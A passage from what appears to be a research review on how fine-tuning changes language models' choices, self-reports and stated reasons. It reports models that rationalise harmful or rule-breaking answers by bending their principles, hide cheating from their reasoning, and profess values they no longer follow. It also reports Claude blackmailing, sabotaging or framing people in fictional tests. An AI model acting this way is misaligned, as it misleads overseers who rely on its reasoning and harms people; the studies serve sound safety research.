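
The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect damage to its abilities, which fell by nearly 7 percentage points. The LoRA adapter left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its near-zero shift. Size did not clearly predict the shift, but the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the two models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

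Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed in which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions but still shifted discrimination by 0.18. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that their code-trained models more often expressed a desire for control, while their advice-trained models more often gave harmful advice. Deception shifted the most for nine of the 13 datasets, so a persona that lies about its reasons is more than a theoretical possibility. But deception was already common before training, so it had little room to rise and even modest increases produced large scores.

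Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they consider the cause of emergent misalignment unsettled. The evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of data, models and training methods, so researchers cannot use the existing results to choose between them.

Mixing ordinary data into the training set can also make the effect seem to disappear. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of normal chat, only one of six models showed significant misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixing can hide misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% normal chat gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but did so 25% of the time when told to answer in a code template. Justifications might behave the same way after bare-choice training, with a model giving its old reasons in ordinary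 conversation and new ones when a question is laid out like the training prompts.

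## July 2025–October 2026: whether choices and self-reports share an internal representation

The dispute over personas and habits is partly about what fine-tuning changes inside a model. If training on choices alters something the model also uses to describe itself, its choices and self-descriptions should change together, but if they depend on separate internal quantities, training could change one without the other. Since July 2025, several teams have investigated this by examining models' activations, mostly in studies of attitudes to risk, and their results seem to conflict.

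### Adapters and steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Much of this work consists of multiplying activations by a matrix of weights, W. A LoRA adapter leaves W frozen and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, so that an input x produces the output

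h = (W + (α/r) B A) x

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor α is fixed, and training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, training at rank 1 adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of 64 million.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the output. This addition is always a multiple of b, and the input affects only its size and sign. A higher rank lets the adapter add vectors in more directions.

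A steering vector v is simpler still, because it adds the same thing whatever the input:

h′ = h + c v

The constant c sets the strength. If a·x hardly varies from one token to the next, a rank-1 adapter is in effect a steering vector. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for perpendicular ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0.

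### One vector behind the choice and the self-report

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that much larger adapters can also act like a single steering vector. (This is a different Wang from the one in the OpenAI persona study.) They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier research, including the one in which models trained on risky choices later called themselves risk-takers. For that task, they trained the model to pick the risky option, or the safe one, in varied scenarios that never labeled either option, then tested whether it identified itself as risky or safe.

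Their adapters had rank 64, so an adapter on one layer could have pushed the activations in 64 independent directions. The researchers recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. Almost all of the 780 pairwise cosines between these vectors were close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was pushing along one line in both texts.

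They then trained a steering vector on the same choices, without an adapter, and it produced the self-reports at least as well as the adapter. Vectors extracted from the adapters also worked, but less reliably on a task about hidden functions. To interpret the vector from a model trained to avoid risk, the researchers looked for the words in the model's vocabulary that it pointed towards most strongly. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

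Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy" hypothesis, that the original model already has a representation of risk that it uses in many tasks, and fine-tuning pushes the model towards it. The same push would make the model more likely to choose the risky option when offered a gamble and to say "risk" when asked about its preferences. The model would describe itself correctly without inspecting its choices, because the description and the choices have the same cause. Retraining that reversed the push should then change both, whereas a description stored separately might stay the same.

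In a harder task, the researchers trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. This is closer to the hypothetical lending case because the choice depends on a feature of the input. Gemma learned the task almost perfectly with either an adapter or a steering vector. A constant vector can produce opposite choices if it changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, so that the model picks up the trigger when there is one, but the evidence for this mechanism is preliminary.

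But when asked about the trigger, the trained models did worse than the original Gemma. Adapters and vectors both failed, so the simplicity of a vector cannot be the whole reason. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which builds a reporting method on this line of research, cites the result as evidence that self-reports get worse when a behaviour depends on a trigger. A model that has learned to choose based on time at address may have the same difficulty reporting its rule, since no general trait like "I prefer risk" sums it up.

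### How little training produces a self-report

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how small an adapter can be and still produce accurate self-reports. They trained Gemma-2-9B on risky choices, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B on a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers they classified as accurate self-reports.

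| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter matched the large one on the risk and code tasks, and single vectors recovered most of its effect. These figures slightly overstate the small adapter's performance, because the researchers report the best-performing layer for each task. They also give no scores for the untrained models, and they list the large adapter's rank as 32 in the results but 64 in the training details.

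The researchers trained some copies of the same Qwen model on risk and others on insecure code. The cosines between the risk vectors and the code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. After the code directions were removed from the risk vectors, accuracy on risk questions was between 92% and 100%. Steering with risk vectors gave only 18% to 22% accuracy on questions about code, and steering with code vectors gave 10% to 11% on questions about risk.

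Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler reading is that the vectors differ because one represents risk and the other represents insecure code, and neither represents self-knowledge. This would fit the hypothesis that training pushes the model towards a concept it already has.

The questions make it hard to rule out the simpler reading, that the vector makes risk-related words more likely in general. A typical question, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", requires a one-word answer, and such a vector would pass it. Others ask for a number from 0 to 100. One check would be to ask whether somebody else, such as the user's sister, prefers risk or safety. If the steered model answers "risk" for her too, its answer about itself is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Some questions about the secret word required longer answers, such as a dictionary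 definition. That game produced the lowest scores, though it is also more complex than the other two tasks.

### Different directions for choices and questionnaires

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used steering vectors instead of fine-tuning. They built the vectors in nine ways for four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested whether each vector changed the models' choices, their self-reports or both.

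They measured choices with two tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are losing cards and how much it could gain or lose, then says how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it says how many times it would pump up a balloon that pays for every pump but bursts at an unknown point. For self-reports, they used two questionnaires. One has 44 items about personality, never mentions risk, and was scored for the traits that go with risk-taking in people. The other has 30 items about risky activities, such as betting a day's income on horses.

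The researchers built most of the vectors by subtracting a model's average activations in one condition from its average in a contrasting one. One type contrasted instructions to take risks in the task with instructions to avoid them. Another contrasted descriptions of bold and cautious people, and a third contrasted descriptions of people with opposite personality profiles. The remaining type used no written descriptions of risk. In its simplest version for the card task, the researchers gave the model 32 boards, ranked them by how many cards it would turn over, and subtracted its average activations on the lower half from those on the upper half.

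They measured each vector's effect as a swing, the difference in the model's answers between adding the vector and subtracting it. Some models respond far more than others to any vector at all, with a tenfold range on the card task. The researchers therefore divided every swing by the standard deviation of the swings that eight random directions produced in the same model, on the same test and at the same strength:

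effect = swing / SD of random swings

An effect counted only if it lay more than 3.5 of these control standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (activities) |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
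| Broad personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from a model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but hardly changed its self-reports. Vectors built from descriptions of people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations and behaviour in none.

The figure of 42.1 is high because random directions barely affect these tasks, and it does not mean that the models became reckless. On the card task, one of the own-choice vectors had a swing of 0.85 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the cards by about 2.3. The 33.4 for risky activities is the least reliable figure in the table. On that questionnaire, the models most affected by random directions were not the ones most affected by the constructed vectors, so dividing by the control did not make the models comparable.

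Weak steering does not explain the split, which persisted when Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength to eight times the original. They also put the text used to create the vectors into the prompt, where its effect was typically 11 times as large. The descriptions of people still changed questionnaire answers much more than choices. The balloon results need some caution because the models put only about 4% of their probability on the bare numbers that the researchers scored.

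A weak link between self-reports and behaviour would fit other evidence about models without special training. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general.

### Removing and combining directions

Vectors built from task instructions moved both choices and self-reports, so they might represent a general attitude to risk. To test this, Kocielnik's team removed suspected shortcuts from them. If q is an unwanted direction of length 1, the edited vector is

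v′ = v − (v·q) q

which has no component along q. They built 12 such shortcut directions, including one from an instruction to turn over many cards, with no mention of risk. Removing all 12 left only 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on choices. One of the original instructions had told the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", so much of its effect was a request for a large number. The own-choice vectors kept 74%.

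The researchers used the same edit to look for overlap between choices and self-reports. After they removed the directions that move self-reports, the instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on choices and the own-choice vectors kept 92%. The instruction vectors also kept their full effect on self-reports after the own-choice directions were removed. The directions that move choices are therefore largely separate, at the point where they enter the model, from those that move self-reports on the questionnaire.

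A stricter test subtracts the unwanted directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, so it also removes any component along them that the injected vector produces later. In the first test, each of the two kinds of choice-moving vector kept about 92% of its effect without the other, which suggested they were separate. In the stricter test, they kept only 61% and 40%. So two vectors can be almost unrelated when injected and still depend on the same later processing. Removing the 12 shortcut directions this way abolished self-report steering, but it also shifted the models' unsteered answers, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer rating questions.

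Finally, Kocielnik's team combined a choice-moving direction B with a self-report-moving direction S:

v = normalize[(1 − β) B + s β S]

Here β, between 0.3 and 0.7, sets the share of S, and s is +1 or −1. With s at +1, choices and self-reports moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s at −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it take more risks while describing itself as more cautious. These percentages are based on the direction of each change, not its size. Raising β made opposite movements more common but weakened the effect on choices.

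Pushing choices and self-reports in opposite directions was harder in some models than in others. In Qwen, these opposed combinations reached their target as often as aligned ones (89%), but in Ministral they did so 29 percentage points less often. Opposed combinations were less likely to work when the direction used to move choices also slightly shifted self-reports the same way when used alone. Choices and self-reports therefore seem to be connected in these models, but only weakly.

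### Training can bring the two together

The open-model replication of the Macbeth experiment suggests that the connection can grow during training. Qwen3-32B's reports caught up with its choices only late in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares an early version of the model with a late one by switching off the adapter one layer after another. The late version depended on layers five or six places closer to the input. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

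They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported its preferences badly after training on all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model learned the choices well and reported its preferences much more accurately. When they trained only the later layers, the accuracy of its reports was around zero or below. Which layers are trained can therefore affect whether a model can describe what it has learned, even when the training data are the same.

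For a more direct test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model, whose self-reports were poor, and the other on top of the late version, whose self-reports were good. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. It averaged 0.08 on the early version and 0.34 on the late one. In the early version, the parts that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers after those that mattered most for reporting. In the late version, both were at layer 38.

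The researchers confirmed the overlap by switching on only the adapter matrices that contributed most to one task and measuring the adapter's effect on the other. On the late version, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

An average of 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the two groups' scores are too similar to tell which group a single model belongs to. All the accurate adapters were also on the version with more training, which could explain part of the difference. Within the early version alone, characters with more overlap had more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

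### Why the results seem to conflict

Kocielnik's team suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a connection that is weak in the original model, and the replication supports this. But neither Wang's team nor Bozoukov's used questionnaires, and Kocielnik's team trained no models, so any explanation of the conflict has to be inferred from the studies' designs.

The vectors came from different sources. Fine-tuning optimises for risky choices across many scenarios, and a general push towards risk produces them efficiently. The own-choice vectors come from comparing boards on which the same model, with the same attitude to risk, turns over more or fewer cards because the odds differ. Adding such a vector might make any board look favourable, so the model would turn over more cards without becoming bolder, and its questionnaire answers would have no reason to change. Kocielnik's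 team found that these vectors kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, as this explanation predicts. The team's 12 shortcut directions covered wording, quantities and answer formats, but not how favourable a board was.

That explanation does not account for the vectors built from descriptions of people, which changed questionnaire answers but not choices. The type of task may matter more here, since a described gamble offers a risky option and a safe one, whereas the card and balloon tasks require a number. In people, too, scores on behavioural risk tasks correlate only weakly with self-reported risk-taking, as Kocielnik and colleagues note. A vector that represents a general attitude to risk might therefore change choices between described gambles but not responses in the card task.

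The self-reports also differ. A vector that makes words about risk more likely could decide a one-word answer to "risk or safety?" but have little effect on whether a model calls itself talkative, so the trained vectors might work less well on a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire also scores some items in reverse, so a general tendency to agree cannot raise its total.

Low cosine similarity between two vectors is weak evidence that they serve different purposes, because nearly perpendicular vectors can serve the same one. When Wang's team trained vectors for the same hidden function from different random starts, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. Evidence that a vector changes one output and not another is more informative.

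### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle most of this by training one steering vector and extracting another using the same gambles and the same models. They would take the four models from the questionnaire study and train a vector in each on bare choices between varied gambles, with the risky option always the target. They would then use the subtraction method to build a second vector from the original model's own choices on those gambles. They would scale the two vectors to shift choices on new gambles by the same amount, then test each on cards, balloons, one-word questions and both questionnaires, with random directions as the control. They would also ask the one-word questions about another person.

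If only the trained vector changes the questionnaire answers, training connects choices with self-reports. If both vectors change the one-word answers and neither changes the questionnaire answers, the apparent conflict comes from how researchers measure self-reports. A third vector, trained to turn over more cards, would show whether the card task is the obstacle. If it also changes the self-reports, the own-choice vectors probably failed because of how they were built.

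None of these studies asked a model to explain a single choice in its own words, so the experiment should include that question too. The researchers could insert the same answer letter with and without the trained vector, then ask the model why it chose that answer. If the steered model cites the upside more often after an identical choice, the vector has changed its justifications as well as its choices. That would not show that the stated reason is faithful, because a constant push towards risk could make a model praise the upside of any option it picked.

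## October 2025–November 2026: new choices justified by old principles

Training can leave a model with a principle and a habit of choosing against it. When such a model explains a choice, it can acknowledge the conflict or reinterpret the principle to permit the choice, which is a form of motivated reasoning. Since October 2025, researchers have deliberately created this conflict and read what the models write. The best-known experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains the reasoning along with the choice, but one team changed a model's choices by fine-tuning it on answers without explanations.

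### Principles that conflict with the reward

Howe and Carroll fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open chat model, on questions from Jan Betley and colleagues' research, in which risk-taking models described themselves as risk-takers. Some questions offer a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. Others offer a reward now or a larger one later. Howe and Carroll trained a separate model to prefer each of the four kinds of option, using about 230 questions per model.

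This was outcome-only reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 16 times, writing its reasoning and then a recommendation. A response scored 1 if it recommended the target option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. An algorithm called KTO then made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

At several points in training, the researchers gave each model about 60 new questions and a constitution that supported the opposite of the choice it was being trained to make. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate rewards received principles that favoured long-term benefit. The researchers also told each model to work through the principles one by one. As training went on, all four models followed the constitution less often and used its principles to defend the option that had earned reward. In one response, a model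 took the immediate reward and interpreted a principle of helpfulness as supporting that choice. It played down a principle about creating value, writing, "I may not even need it in a year".

The trend appeared in both directions on the risk questions. A model trained to make safe choices justified caution with principles that favoured risk, and a model trained to make risky choices did the reverse. Neither Llama's usual tendency to choose or avoid risk nor a special sensitivity to dangerous topics can therefore explain the result.

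To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the constitution, the question and the reasoning, then score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two authors also scored 50 random responses from the eighth round of training on immediate rewards. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. In one case they disagreed completely, with a 1 against a 5. The researchers also computed Cohen's kappa,

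κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. With scores of 1 and 2 in one group and 3 to 5 in the other, kappa was 0.802, which is high.

That check covers one model at one stage of training, and the human rater was an author of the paper. Gemini also misses some cases, such as the response about not needing the reward in a year, which it gave a 1. The researchers ran each experiment once. With 60 test questions, chance could move a rate near 50% by about 13 percentage points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate.

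### Answering before considering the principles

The prompt asked the model what it believed the right answer was before it worked through the constitution. This looks like a request for rationalisation, because the model commits to an answer and then has to defend it. Howe and Carroll reply that the constitution is in the prompt from the start and the model writes its whole response in one go, so it "knows" when it first answers that it will have to follow the principles plausibly.

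The reply shows that the model could have taken the principles into account in its first answer, but that answer can still influence what the model writes next. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models explained whichever option had been randomly placed in the conversation. A second version of the test provides better evidence. Its prompt told the model to follow the constitution rigorously and did not ask for an answer first. The models complied more often on average, but in most settings their compliance still fell as training went on, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. Asking for the answer first therefore probably makes the effect larger without being its only cause.

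It is also unclear how much of the increase reflects a new way of arguing. Genuine reasoning declined about as fast as compliance did. Any response that goes through a list of principles and then picks an option that conflicts with them almost has to distort them, so more violations would raise the share of distorted reasoning even if the model argued for each answer exactly as it did before training. A control like the one described earlier, in which the untrained model has to continue from the forbidden answer, would show how much of the increase comes from changed choices alone.

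The principles in these justifications came from the prompt rather than from anything Llama held before training, so strictly the model was not using old values to justify new choices. The prompt also required the model to discuss the principles, so the experiment cannot show how often a model brings one up unasked. Howe and Carroll cite an earlier case that is closer to asking for reasons after the fact. In 2024, Williams and colleagues took models that do not reason before answering, trained them to act unsafely, and asked them to justify their actions. The justifications also showed motivated reasoning.

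### Teaching a model why

A model might be less likely to bend a principle if its training also included the reason for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a related idea at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional workplaces where it could reach its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on various sets of examples and measured how often it did these things.

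| Examples used for fine-tuning | Average rate of bad actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

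The researchers elicited the extra ethical reasoning by adding instructions about values to the prompt while generating the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The model declines the bad action in every example in the second and third rows, and the two rows differ mainly in the explanation it gives.

This is evidence that reasons in training data affect later choices, which is the reverse of the effect that bare choices might have on reasons. The comparison with bare-choice training is also imperfect, because even the examples with less ethical reasoning contained long analyses of the situation, and both the added instructions and the final rewrite could have improved the responses in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues measured what the models did, but not whether the models' stated reasons were the actual causes of their behavior.

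They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution. These models reported different beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Adding high-quality examples of the assistant following the constitution did not eliminate the difference, which was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn principles partly as facts about a named character, much as GPT-4o may have learned Macbeth's condo preferences.

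Chloe Li (not the Li in the dispute over personas) and colleagues studied the link between rules and reasons more directly in 2026. Their method, model spec midtraining, trains a model on documents about a written specification of its behaviour, after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They compared a specification that only listed rules with one that also explained the values behind those rules. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

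Documents of this kind can also affect what a model infers from examples that fit more than one motive. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits Li and colleagues with first showing this. Li's team used a preference for six cheeses common in America, such as Colby and mild cheddar, over six European ones, such as Stilton and Roquefort. The preference is a good test because someone could make the same choices out of patriotism, thrift or a dislike of strong flavours.

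### One set of choices, three explanations

Mohammad Omar Khursheed, Thomas Morris and Fabien Roger borrowed the two sets of cheeses for *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that had the same five rules but gave different motives for them. Two of the rules were to prefer the listed cheeses and to favour America, and the other three concerned honesty, harm and gaming evaluations.

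The researchers asked each model 360 questions about pairs of cheeses and 600 about pairs of companies. All three models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company, which the original gpt-oss-20b rarely did. But they gave different reasons, as in these explanations for recommending Monterey Jack over Époisses, a strong French cheese.

| How the model learned its rules | Its reason for the choice |
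|---|---|
| As an assignment | A rule in its constitution gives it a fixed preference |
| As serving America | The purchase keeps money, jobs and dairy technology in America |
| With no motive | Monterey Jack is mild, slightly sharp and melts well |

Nearly identical choices came with three different explanations, so the choices alone did not determine the reasons. The last explanation is a substitute justification, and an awkward one, because that model's constitution told it to describe taste factually without treating taste as grounds for preferring a cheese. The model seems to have broken one part of that rule while explaining a choice that followed another.

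The other two models' constitutions specified what to say when a user asks why, and their training documents repeated those reasons. A later stage of reinforcement learning included questions about each model's motives and rewarded answers that matched its constitution. The model with no motive had no such questions in its training. The experiment therefore shows that developers can teach a reason separately from a choice, but it doesn't show which reason a model would come up with if it saw only the choices.

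The answers also don't show that the stated reasons decided the models' choices. Researchers could test this, because the two constitutions make different predictions. Under the patriotic one, a model should like a disliked cheese more if its production moves to Wisconsin, and a liked cheese less if its production moves abroad. Under the assigned one, facts about a cheese make no difference. Researchers could tell both models that Époisses now comes from Wisconsin and Monterey Jack from France, then ask again. If the patriotic model still recommended Monterey Jack, the American jobs it cited would not be the deciding factor, even if that reason fitted the constitution.

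### Citing a rule while breaking it

Khursheed's team then trained the three models, and the original gpt-oss-20b, with reinforcement learning that rewarded some harmful answers, so the reward conflicted with the rule on avoiding harm. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled the reasoning that came before each harmful answer.

By the end of training, for 92% of their harmful answers, the three models had first argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model, which often gave no justification. The trained models typically restated the rule as a ban on serious harm, then classed the request as not serious. These are old-value justifications in the full sense, because the models had learned the rule before this training and now cited it to defend answers it forbids.

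Part of the gap arises because harm came up far more often in the three models' reasoning. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning described the request as harmful or discussed whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. Among those answers, the three models still narrowed the rule more often, in about 72% of cases compared with about 25% for the original.

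The models' earlier training may explain this. One stage included written reasoning that referred to whichever rule was relevant, so the models probably began the new training with a habit of checking their rules. Responses received less reward when the check ended in refusal than when it ended in an exemption. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the exemptions, even though no one graded the reasoning. The same kind of selection could have taught the loan model to interpret one deficit in two ways. Khursheed's team did not test this explanation, but it fits the observation that the models narrowed their rules instead of ceasing to mention them.

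A rule can also appear in a model's reasoning without having much effect on its answers. The team trained another model on the constitution with no motive, leaving out the rule about harm. Halfway through the new training, this model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the test requests. Models trained on the three constitutions that included the rule averaged between 55.0% and 64.3%, compared with 81.9% for the original model. The earlier training had slowed the change, but including the rule made no visible difference. By the end of the new training, the delay had largely disappeared. Showing two of the models the constitution again at the halfway point reduced their harmful answers but left most of the effect in place, so forgetting can't be the main explanation.

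The motive given for the rules made little difference. All three models gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued their way around the rule about equally often. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that explaining values reduces such reinterpretation, but they tested models on fixed evaluations, whereas these models had since been rewarded for breaking a rule. Explaining a rule might help a model resist ordinary temptation to break it, but not sustained training to do so. The motive was also unusual, because it asked a model to avoid harm for the sake of America's lead in AI, and the researchers trained only one model on each constitution.

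*It's Just a Small Weapon* cites a similar result from September 2026 by Colognese and Ward, who gave models characters with different attitudes to cheating and then rewarded cheating. When models with characters opposed to cheating learned to cheat anyway, they showed more motivated reasoning and more cheating that their reasoning never mentioned. A strong prior value may therefore lead to both excuses and omissions. For anyone who oversees a model by reading its reasoning, a mention of the right principle is weak evidence that the model followed it.

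### Overriding a principle with bare answers

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues is the first described here to train a model on bare choices, which it does in its last stage. It starts with a model that has a known principle it can use to justify new choices.

The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a set of rules called the Charter, which never mentions cost. After general training as a chat assistant, the model was trained on 8,192 assignments whose target outputs gave only the chosen crew. In one prompt, for a voyage of difficulty 4, the model must answer with a single ledger line and no explanation. The fees in each crew's quote add up to these totals.

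| Crew | Skill | Total quote, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Only Kest meets the Charter's requirement that a crew's skill be at least the difficulty of the voyage, and Kest is also the cheapest. The target, Kest, is therefore equally good evidence for a dispatcher who follows the Charter and one who maximises profit. If Uvara had asked 200 coins less, the two dispatchers would have chosen different crews.

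When the motives agreed in all 8,192 examples, the model followed the Charter in 90% of new cases where they conflicted. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with conflicts in which the target was the more profitable crew, the rate fell to 13%.

The 2% figure makes this sound stranger than it is. In the simple model used earlier for personas, each example multiplies the odds of one motive over another by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the target. Let r be that ratio, Charter over profit, on a conflicting example. Then

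odds after = odds before × 1^8028 × r^164

The 8,028 examples on which the motives agree leave the odds unchanged, and the other 164 all favour profit. Even if r were as high as 0.9, the odds of the Charter would shrink by a factor of about 30 million. Fine-tuning changes the model less than this formula predicts. When Baines and colleagues reversed the experiment, with documents about profit and 164 answers that favoured the Charter, the model still picked the profitable crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. But the formula explains how a few answers can outweigh a very large amount of text if only those answers distinguish the motives.

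The researchers also varied the price of the crew that the Charter required. After training in which the motives always agreed, the model followed the Charter about as often whether that crew was slightly or much more expensive. After the 2% change, it followed the Charter far less as the price rose, so by this test price had become a deciding factor.

In ordinary conversation, both versions of the model recalled the Charter's clauses, endorsed the Charter at about the same rate, and were about equally likely to claim that they put rules before profit. That claim was mostly false for the version trained on the 164 conflicting answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on bare answers can change a model's choices without changing the values it professes.

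These statements are self-descriptions, so they do not show how the model would justify sending a particular crew. If it drew on the same principles, it would have to explain why an unqualified crew met the Charter's requirements, or else mention the price. Most conditions had only one training run, though the drop in Charter-following recurred in two smaller models, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

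This result differs from the risk-taking and Macbeth experiments, in which models began to report the preferences implied by their training choices. The amount of contrary evidence may explain the difference. Every example in those experiments expressed the new preference, whereas only 164 did here. The Charter model had also been trained on millions of words describing its old principle, while GPT-4o had no earlier description of Macbeth's taste in condos. A larger share of profitable choices might eventually change the model's justifications too, as Qwen3-32B's reports came to match its choices late in training.

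### When a model goes on citing an old principle

In each of these experiments, the prompt or earlier training had made the principle easy to cite. Howe and Carroll's prompt told the model to discuss it, Khursheed's team had trained their models on reasoning that referred to it, and the Charter model had been given a lot of text about it. A lender that fine-tunes an ordinary chat model would usually do none of this deliberately. But developers have already trained such models to talk about fairness, safety and honesty, so the models may cite those principles just as easily when a user asks for reasons.

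The kind of training probably affects how well the old principle seems to fit. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at finding exemptions, which bare-choice training does not. A model trained on bare choices could therefore defend a choice it has already made more clumsily than the models in the reinforcement-learning studies, making the defence easier for a reader to catch.

Much may also depend on how exact the principle is. "Serious harm" and "long-term benefit" are vague enough to fit a new choice, but a rule that a crew's skill must be at least 4 is not. Baines and colleagues saw what can happen with an exact rule when they used reinforcement learning on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with its reasoning switched on. The reasoning often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted it word for word. The model then picked the profitable crew anyway,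 without reconciling that choice with the Charter. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

In the lending case, a model that used to say "ability to repay comes first" could probably justify its new choices by the same principle, because it could present almost any applicant as able to repay. But if it used to say it picks whoever has more income left after debts, it would have to misstate a number to justify picking the other applicant.

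## June 2026: training explanations alongside behaviour

A developer who wants a model's stated reasons to match its choices could train both at once. But the training explanations are accurate only for the model as it was when they were collected, so if its behaviour changes during training, it may learn to describe an earlier version of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that, under some conditions, a model trained on fixed descriptions of its old behaviour described its current behaviour better than its old behaviour.

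### Old labels and a penalty for drift

The explanations in this study are predictions about a cue, a part of the prompt that might influence the answer. In the main task, the prompt was a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the cue was a line such as "Hint: A". Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question with and without the hint, then turned the two answers into a label such as "would change to B". They trained the model to give this label when asked how its answer would change without the cue. The training loss was

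L = mean of [−log p(e|q)] + λ × mean of [KL(p_0(y|x) ‖ p(y|x))]

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss on the explanation e, given the question q about the cue. The second covers the model's ordinary answers y to prompts x, and penalises drift from the original model's probabilities p_0. In the main experiments its weight, λ, was 1. The size of the drift is

KL(p_0 ‖ p) = Σ p_0 log (p_0 / p)

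summed over the possible answers. If the original model gave A 70% and B 30%, moving to 50% each costs 0.08, while moving to 10% and 90% costs 1.03. Small shifts are cheap, so some answers changed despite the penalty. The paper illustrates this with one hinted question.

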